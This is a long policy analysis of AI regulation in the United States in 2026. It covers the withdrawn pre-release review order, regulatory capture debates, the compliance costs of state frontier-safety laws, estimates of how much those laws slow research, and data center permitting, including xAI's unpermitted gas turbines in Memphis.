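In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In response, the White House drafted an order under which labs could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could find weaknesses and prepare defenses. The draft ruled out any licensing requirement. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way.

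The industry was divided over the draft. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor. Other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, as The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported. Sacks had told officials he could live with the order, but he changed his mind the night before the ceremony and called Trump in the morning. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* sets out his three arguments and the officials' replies to the last two:

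- Labs would feel obliged to seek clearance, whatever the order said, for fear of what might happen if they didn't.
- Reviews could hold up even small updates. Officials answered that the order covered only frontier models.
- A later president could use the system more harshly. Officials replied that no later president would be bound by the order anyway.

The last reply is legally correct but doesn't address part of the worry. A president who inherits a working review system can make it compulsory more easily than one who has to build it first.

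The role of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is less clear. The Washington Post reported that they helped persuade Trump to cancel the order. In Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk calls this false, and both Musk and Meta say the conversations took place after the decision. Trump may not have needed much persuading. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source says the president "just hates regulation", so a phone call may have affected the timing more than the policy.

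The objections delayed the order by only 12 days, but they also shortened its window. The version Trump signed on June 2 has a voluntary 30-day window, and *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) describes it as softer than the industry had expected. The objections did not keep the government out of release decisions, since officials halted the launch of an Anthropic model that same month.

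The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that stopping the May order would leave officials to make such decisions case by case, with no stable rules. They accepted that a 90-day review was a real drawback in a fast-moving race, but argued that companies were risking a harsher, panicked response later.

Industry allies needed to convince only one person to stop the May order, but to get the moratorium they had to win over a whole chamber that was also hearing from governors and parents. Companies therefore have more power to block new federal rules than to abolish state ones. This matters most for the slowdown rules Amodei wants, because none of them exists yet.

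### Two charges of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. Critics accuse AI companies of it on two opposite grounds.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses companies of buying deregulation. It points out that the Trump administration dropped or settled investigations into several large technology companies that had courted the president, and that most of these companies wanted to override state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

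Steinhauser's claim is wrong about the 2026 elections, at least for the two main AI networks. Public First outspent Leading the Future, and half the money Public First had raised by September came from a frontier lab. The timing also counts against the claim, because Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Technology donors had supported Trump's 2024 campaign, so money may still have influenced that decision, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Supporters of a single federal standard also have a respectable argument, since complying with many different state laws costs more.

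Sacks makes the opposite accusation, that leading labs want rules because rules would shut out their rivals. In October 2025 he called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*), and he made a similar charge when the labs called for pacing. Rules can favor large companies, because a fixed compliance cost takes a bigger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate.

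The usual answer to the concern that regulation protects incumbents is to exempt small companies. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require audits and published safety plans only from developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up would be exempt until it had become a serious competitor. Amodei has asked for an agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs, which seems unlikely to protect the company's lead. The concern is more convincing when incumbents write the standards themselves, as they could in a self-regulatory organization or under the September accord.

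The industry is less united than both charges imply. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as possible, including abroad, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on sales to China. Meta opposes state AI laws and pays for campaigns to elect friendly state politicians. It also trails the leading labs, so rules that the leaders can easily meet may hurt it more. OpenAI backed the May order and, according to Semafor, was promoting regulation in the states, even as its president funded the main network opposed to state rules. Anthropic wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further.

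AI companies disagree even on the details of pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that a cap on compute would hurt Nvidia's sales directly, while the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers would not. OpenAI's threshold proposal gives the government no role in enforcement.

### Faster progress, or someone else's bill?

So far, company influence seems to have changed who bears the costs of AI more than how fast frontier AI develops. Cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 would have brought each release forward by up to 60 days if every lab had used the whole window. Later models would have gained much less time, because research continues during a review.

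Most of the state laws that the moratorium would have affected dealt with uses of AI, such as deepfakes, discrimination and chatbots for children. Removing them would have saved companies money and left the people affected to bear more of the harm. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on which Anthropic lobbied, would make data center developers pay electricity costs that now fall on households, so defeating it would also save companies money and leave those costs with the public. Even if such laws reduced a lab's compute by 1%, they would delay its progress by only about two days.

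Companies could affect the pace much more by preventing a rule that directly limits research. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would reduce research effort by roughly a fifth to a quarter, on the earlier estimate. If Congress never passes it, company opposition may be part of the reason, but so may Trump's dislike of regulation, fear of China or doubts about enforcement. Anthropic also supports the rule, which makes it hard to treat the rule's failure as a victory for the industry.

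### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Polls before the election had found that voters didn't rank AI among their main concerns, so the exit poll doesn't mean AI caused the Democratic victory, but it does give lawmakers a reason to fear voters more than the industry's money.

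A strict federal law will still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted yes, they would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A company that wants to stop a bill has to persuade only the president or enough senators to block it.

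Companies that want to override state laws now need Democratic support, because Democrats can block any bill that does so. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

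Lawmakers have some options that don't require a separate AI law. Committees can order executives to testify and demand records of safety incidents, which would make Congress less dependent on what labs choose to reveal. Party leaders can also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. The current Republican speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

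States have even more freedom to act. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won full control of six more state governments. Those states can pass AI laws without 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature.

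## What safety rules cost developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and labs that sell in Europe must follow the European Union's AI Act. Supporters of deregulation argue that such laws slow American labs down. The size of any slowdown depends on how much work the laws add to what a lab already does, and on whether researchers have to wait for that work to be finished.

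### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and manage the risks of using their own models internally
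- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- send the state a summary of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three months

Any developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

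A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

A lab does not need California's permission to train or release a model, and it writes its own safety framework. But once the lab publishes that framework, breaking it is illegal, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

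Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and they brought it into line with California's law in March, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws' scope and core duties as largely identical, although New York's law exempts universities doing research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

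Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring an annual outside audit. A pre-passage version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the company follows its framework and to assess its internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents but doesn't have to test the models. Developers also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

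The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Above that level, a developer must test its model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

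| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
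| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are tiny for the companies that face them. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that cared only about money would rather pay California's fine than delay a major release by an hour, though bad publicity could cost it more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is much larger. At 3% of annualized third-quarter revenue, it would be about $2 billion for Anthropic, or 11 days of sales.

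According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's legislators softened a proposed fine of up to $10 million and narrowed some definitions of a safety incident to cases that cause actual harm. As a result, a lab usually has to report stolen model weights only if someone gets hurt.

### Work the labs were already doing

A safety law adds to developers' costs only where it requires more than they would have done anyway. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise found that, across the states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

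SB 53 mostly makes it harder for the leading labs to drop safety commitments they have already made. Anthropic loosened some of its own in February 2026. The law still allows a large developer to do that, but the developer must publish the revised commitments and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, supports this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

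The laws also share most of their definitions, so a lab can largely use one compliance program for all of them. Dunne (2026) suggests in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the states coordinated. The complaint about 50 different rulebooks is more convincing for rules on using AI. Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they need to do it.

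California could still make its law more expensive for developers through the details. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. A lab could meet a loose standard by reusing documents it already has, while a detailed standard might require new tests for every model.

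### Alexander's estimate: a few days

In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated that safety testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated the yearly budgets of two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a lab to do similar work itself, because companies pay higher salaries, and expected the GPT-6 training run to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion.

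People at the labs told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested that the total would be 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to include outside audits and a way to track where chips are.

If compute costs 1% more and a lab's budget stays the same, the lab can buy about 1% less compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that delays the lab by 2.3 days. A 2% cost increase delays it by 4.5 days, and the $25 million of testing alone delays it by less than six hours.

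Alexander also considered the possibility that his estimate was ten times too low. Costs would then rise by 10%, which would delay a lab by 22 days. Ten burdens of that size would multiply costs by 2.6 and delay a lab by about seven months, so his conclusion depends on the rules staying few and cheap.

His figure for the training run looks too high. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on research computing across all its models. The $25 million is 0.2% of that, which still delays the company by only half a day.

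Outside checking may cost more than Alexander assumed. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to Anthropic, says the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, eight times Alexander's figure for testing and about 1.7% of what Anthropic spends on research computing. If the money came out of that budget, the delay would be about four days. The actual delay is probably shorter, because Anthropic currently has more cash than it can spend on computing capacity.

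### Krishnan's reply: slower research

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but rejected his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a lab can't treat safety work as a separate expense, because researchers run fewer experiments when they have to answer evaluators' questions, wait for decisions and coordinate with more people. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by far more than 2.5%, though he grants that they also prevent expensive mistakes.

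Slower research lowers the rate of progress, whereas the more expensive compute that Alexander describes causes a one-off shift. Krishnan gives no figure for AI labs. The table uses 2.5%, which is the legal department's share of Facebook's staff, and 10%, which is an invented figure.

| Effect of the rules | Delay to a milestone 1 year away | 2 years away | 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute costs 1% more | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
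| Compute costs 2% more | 4.5 days | 4.5 days | 4.5 days |
| All progress is 2.5% slower | 9 days | 19 days | 47 days |
| All progress is 10% slower | 41 days | 81 days | 203 days |

The last two rows overstate the effect of slower research, because new chips and data centers keep arriving while researchers deal with paperwork. If software accounts for about half of progress, the actual delays are roughly half as long as those rows show.

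Krishnan's argument works better for some duties than for others. A small team can write the quarterly summary and the release report without delaying anyone else's work. But SB 53 also makes a large developer describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. If that review kept researchers from using each new model for a week, they would be working with a model about 0.3 ECI points behind the newest one and would lose about 2% of their research effort, based on the earlier estimate of 9% per point. The law doesn't set the length of the review, though, and Anthropic has chosen to wait two weeks before using new models for most AI research.

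Krishnan also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom labs want to hire would welcome more compliance work. A reader with friends in AI research replied that most of them want to build AGI responsibly, and that many have moved to Anthropic. In the July open letter, more than 1,200 lab employees asked for the tools to slow AI down. This supports the reader's view, because people who want such tools seem unlikely to quit over a transparency report.

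Alexander's warning that rules accumulate has held up better. Illinois passed its audit requirement about eight months after he said outside audits were the likely next step. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent verifiers, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), and a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the California bills, which suggests they didn't expect the bills to cause long delays.

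Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Few models would reach that point, but one that did could be delayed for months. Alexander's percentages leave out such delays.

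### Evidence that would settle the argument

SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, and Ziosi and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics and coding since it passed. Those advances make a very large slowdown unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed. A 2.5% slowdown would take about 0.35 points off the ECI's yearly gain of 14, far too little to detect from a handful of releases, and even a 10% slowdown would take off only 1.4 points.

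Comparing labs with and without the rules won't work either. All three frontier labs are above the revenue threshold, and they have no reason to train one model for California and another for Texas.

The labs' own records would be more useful, because they could show how many days a model's release was held up only by a required document, and how many experiments each researcher ran before and after a new duty began. If Alexander is right, models rarely wait and a few specialists do nearly all the extra work, whereas if Krishnan is right, experiments take longer even in teams that have nothing to do with compliance. Because Illinois's audits begin on a known date, January 1, 2028, researchers could check this by comparing records from before and after. They would need the labs' cooperation, since SB 53 requires labs to report incidents and risks but not the time they spend complying.

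Alexander's estimate seems closer for the duties now in force, mainly because the labs were already doing much of what those duties require. Anthropic has decided to put off its next training run by at least six weeks, nearly 20 times the delay that a 1% rise in costs would cause. Krishnan's concern is more serious for rules that make researchers wait for an outsider's approval.

### Copyright and liability

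The largest known copyright payment by a frontier lab has had little effect on its pace. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was a third of its 2025 revenue, but at its third-quarter 2026 rate Anthropic takes in that much in about eight days.

The settlement also left Anthropic free to train on books it acquires legally. The judge had already ruled that training on purchased books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that keeping pirated copies was not. A ruling that training itself infringes copyright could affect labs far more than any payment, because they would have to license or remove much of their data, and better data may be responsible for much of recent software progress.

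The cost of liability is harder to estimate because the largest claims would follow accidents that haven't happened. The state safety laws add little liability. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek fines, and lawmakers amended the act to say that it creates no new way for private citizens to sue. People can still bring ordinary lawsuits, and a lab that fears them may test for longer even if no regulator tells it to.

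### Why studies of small firms may mislead

Economists have found clear cases in which regulation reduced innovation. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties under labor law. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched French company records with patents to see how firms responded when demand for their exports rose. Firms just below 50 employees increased their patenting much less than others, apparently because growing would have brought the extra duties. The economists used a growth model fitted to the data to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. The rules reduced minor inventions more than radical ones.

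Privacy law seems to have had a larger effect on apps. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. The study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could explain part of the drop.

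In their 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies. After GDPR took effect, the number of venture deals in the EU fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40%. Their data covered only the first few months, when investors were least sure how regulators would apply the law.

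Frontier labs have much less reason than these firms to stay below a regulatory threshold. A French company with 49 employees can avoid the rules by not hiring anyone else. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, passing the $500 million threshold, and turning away customers to avoid writing a safety framework would have made no sense.

Fixed compliance costs also matter far less to a company of Anthropic's size. A lab that has promised to spend $900 billion on computing can't give up in response to a new law, as an app developer with few users might.

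Small firms still matter to the frontier as customers and future rivals. Alexander worries more about rules on use, such as Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. If such rules reduced a lab's revenue enough to cut its compute by 10%, they would delay the lab by 24 days, about ten times the delay from Alexander's 1%. The delay would take time to appear, because labs book computing capacity far ahead. Rules that discouraged new competitors could also reduce the pressure on the leaders to hurry.

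### Can good rules speed development up?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries are wrong to drop safety rules in order to win an AI race. This strategy depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects: that extra speed creates a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer.

On the first point, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures exaggerate the convergence, because scores bunch together when the best models are close to the maximum. There was still a gap in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a level that OpenAI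 had passed about four months earlier.

So the American lead is short but has lasted. This also supports Abiri's case against deregulation, since a delay of two to five days would barely reduce a four-month lead. A rule that delayed every American lab by six months could eliminate it.

The estimates for existing state laws also support Abiri on the second assumption. Abiri goes further and claims that well-designed rules often speed up development, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

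Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies can test new products under supervision. Abiri reports that the sandbox cut approval time by 40% and that participants raised 15% more money. But the 40% is relative to the regulator's normal process, so it shows that a regulator can reduce a delay it causes, not that companies move faster than they would if no approval were required. Investors may also have favored participants partly because the regulator had selected them.

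The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set review deadlines. That is a large improvement for drug companies, but a 9.9-month wait before each AI release would still put the public frontier more than 11 ECI points behind where it could be. An AI regulator with enough staff and firm deadlines would likewise cause much less delay than one without them.

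Environmental rules provide better support because some of them led companies to invent things. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and Abiri credits that requirement with starting the electric car revolution. Abiri also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. These rules changed what companies invented, so by analogy, AI safety rules might produce better ways to monitor models or protect their weights without making the models more capable any sooner.

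Two other pieces of evidence have little to do with AI law. IBM cut its clearance time for outside data by 58% after adopting a set of data standards, but those were industry standards and IBM reported the result itself. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors said clear regulation was the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

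The third assumption is mainly about security, but part of it affects the race, because rivals can steal an American lab's models if the lab moves fast and protects them badly. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased model weights, so a safety rule could help preserve the American lead.

A rule can also save time more directly. Alexander argues that a modest law now could prevent a disaster that would lead governments to overreact. Suppose such a disaster would halt frontier training for six months. A law that delays developers by 2.3 days would, on average, save more time than it takes if it lowered the chance of that halt by 1.3 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much SB 53 reduces the risk, and it may do so very little for a lab that was already following its own framework.

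### When slower adoption is better

Even rules that slow AI down may be worthwhile. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) set out the economic argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology makes each sector of the economy more productive but might cause serious harm, and society learns only over time whether it will. If the harm appears, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

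A sector that waits to adopt a new technology loses the extra output it would have produced in the meantime, but it can still decide never to adopt the technology if it proves harmful. The best path is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up as the sector gains experience without a disaster, which makes one seem less likely. Companies adopt too fast when they ignore part of the harm to others.

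Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption, because in the model the damage grows along with the technology's productivity. If AI that is twice as capable can also do twice as much harm, a mistake does more harm even as the benefits of moving quickly increase. The result depends on the damage being large and hard to reverse. If companies could easily switch off a harmful system, there would be much less reason to wait.

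Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of a technology, so their argument applies more directly to hospitals and banks than to a lab training a model. A lab could keep improving its models while customers adopted them gradually, although lower sales would eventually leave it less to spend on compute. The nearest equivalent of adoption for a frontier lab is letting a new model do AI research inside the company.

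The argument also depends on society learning something while it waits. California must publish a summary of reported safety incidents every year from January 2027, but the early summaries may contain very little, because few incidents count under SB 53 unless someone gets hurt.

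## Permits, power and land for data centers

A large AI data center needs land, electricity, buildings and chips, and no single authority controls them all. Since July 2025 federal officials have been loosening rules on land and electricity. These rules could affect frontier AI development more than a safety law, because one missing permit or power line can leave billions of dollars' worth of chips unused.

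### From empty land to running chips

A developer starts by buying or leasing a site. On private land, a city or county usually decides whether zoning allows a data center. Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency plays a substantial part, for example by owning the land, granting a permit or paying much of the cost. If that review requires a full environmental impact statement, the statement takes three years on average for certain projects, according to Frazier in *From Paralysis to Progress*.

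The developer then needs power. Before a site can connect to the grid, the local utility and the regional grid operator study whether existing lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would need. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the grid operators' rules, while states control siting and retail electricity service. Many data centers will depend on new power plants, which also have to wait for a grid connection. The median wait for a plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months more recently, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

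A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. The developer then needs an air permit from a state or local agency and a manufacturer that has turbines available. Waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

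Construction is quicker: Epoch AI puts the build time for a gigawatt-scale site at 2.1 years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years. The chips go in last. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, while workers fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

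Epoch measures build time from when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or construction until the site reaches one gigawatt of power capacity. Its two-year figure therefore excludes the earlier months of zoning hearings and grid applications, as well as projects that never break ground. A faster permit could get a site finished sooner without changing that figure.

### What changed after July 2025

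President Trump signed the main federal permitting order on July 23, 2025. The Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) shows that it covers AI data centers needing more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power, as well as the power lines, turbines and chip factories they depend on. Trump told agencies to:

- exempt more kinds of federal action from detailed environmental review, and presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger one
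- publish permit timetables and move eligible projects onto a faster track
- change rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws that affect these projects
- assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, instead of project by project
- offer federal land for data centers

Most of these instructions start a process inside an agency and don't approve any particular building. A gigawatt site begun that day would still be unfinished at the usual build time, so it is too early to see the full effect. So far there are mostly deals, exemptions and proposed rules.

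The largest data center announcements have been for projects on federal land. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt data center at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) reports that the department expects construction to finish in 2031, and that state utility regulators still have to approve the power agreement. Construction would therefore finish at least four years after the announcement, twice the usual build time reported by Epoch. However, the project includes its own power plant, and parts of it may open sooner.

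The department announced a similar project in Ohio in March and picked a contractor in July to negotiate a lease in South Carolina. It had also promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had asked for there, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Data centers built on free land still need power, which is harder to secure. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* modeled energy costs at 31 candidate sites and found that nearly every one lacked enough generating capacity for a gigawatt data center.

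The changes to air pollution rules are more immediate. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, reports that data center developers have obtained presidential exemptions from limits on toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene. It also reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now lets data centers begin construction before they have an air permit. That could save a developer as much time as the permit review takes, which was between two and six months in the two Memphis-area cases described below.

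The EPA's repeal of limits on power plants' carbon emissions, announced in September 2026, didn't remove an obstacle from any data center that has already opened, because the limits would have started in the 2030s. The repeal may persuade companies to keep old coal plants open or build new gas plants. By 2028, pollution linked to data centers could add more than $20 billion a year to health spending and play a part in about 1,300 early deaths, according to a projection by former EPA employees that The New Republic cites. The projection doesn't account for the recent rollbacks.

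Grid reform has moved more slowly. In June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large power users or propose better ones, which was less than the administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). All six have now filed proposals, which differ on costs, when a site must cut its power use, and whether it must supply its own power (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026).

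The benefits are still years away under the plan from PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the East Coast. PJM would study a data center and the new power plant serving it together, in a single 12-month process that it says should be twice as fast as the current one. It expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first studies would therefore finish in late 2028, and work on the required upgrades could begin only after that.

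FERC has also blocked PJM's proposal that large new users, such as data centers, line up extra power or risk losing electricity first in an emergency. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the proposal intruded on the states' authority. The decision spared developers a cost but did not increase the electricity supply. PJM still expects a shortage from 2027, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

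### Colossus in Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI has built data centers faster than anyone else. It announced its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, and by early September Musk said the site's 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were online. Fortune (2024) reported him saying the whole job took 122 days. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it was told the job would take 24 months, and that it doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

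xAI saved time by moving into a vacant Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building. It also started generating power before the grid could supply enough. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, written by lawyers who oppose the company in court, says gas turbines began arriving soon after the announcement and that the county had no permits on file for them in August 2024. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. After the lawyers threatened to sue that June, xAI removed the ones without permits, and on July 2 the county approved 15, about six months after the company had applied.

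xAI's Colossus data center was running months before Trump took office in January 2025, so his deregulation can't explain how quickly it was built. xAI used an empty factory, and the county allowed "temporary" turbines without permits, which explains much more of the speed.

xAI used the same method for a second site, Colossus 2. It put the data center in Memphis and the turbines a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi, where it had bought a former power plant in July 2025. Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that run for less than a year, and its regulators treated turbines on flatbed trailers as mobile. The site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for large sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

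The number of turbines in Southaven grew from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and residents complained of nearly constant noise. In January 2026, the EPA said that even portable turbines need permits. xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines that month and got it 55 days later, on March 10. The approval came a week after a discussion of the project at the White House, according to Wittenberg's *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (2026).

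xAI may not have needed to start without a permit. If it had applied when it bought the Southaven site, and Mississippi had answered as quickly as it later did, xAI would have had a permit by early September 2025. The permit requirement might then have delayed it by weeks rather than the nine months by which it beat its rivals. But regulators might have been slower, and a permit could have required cleaner equipment that took longer to get.

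The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. It is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). At one violation a day, that could reach about $45 million a year, which would hardly deter a company that finishes a project of this size months sooner.

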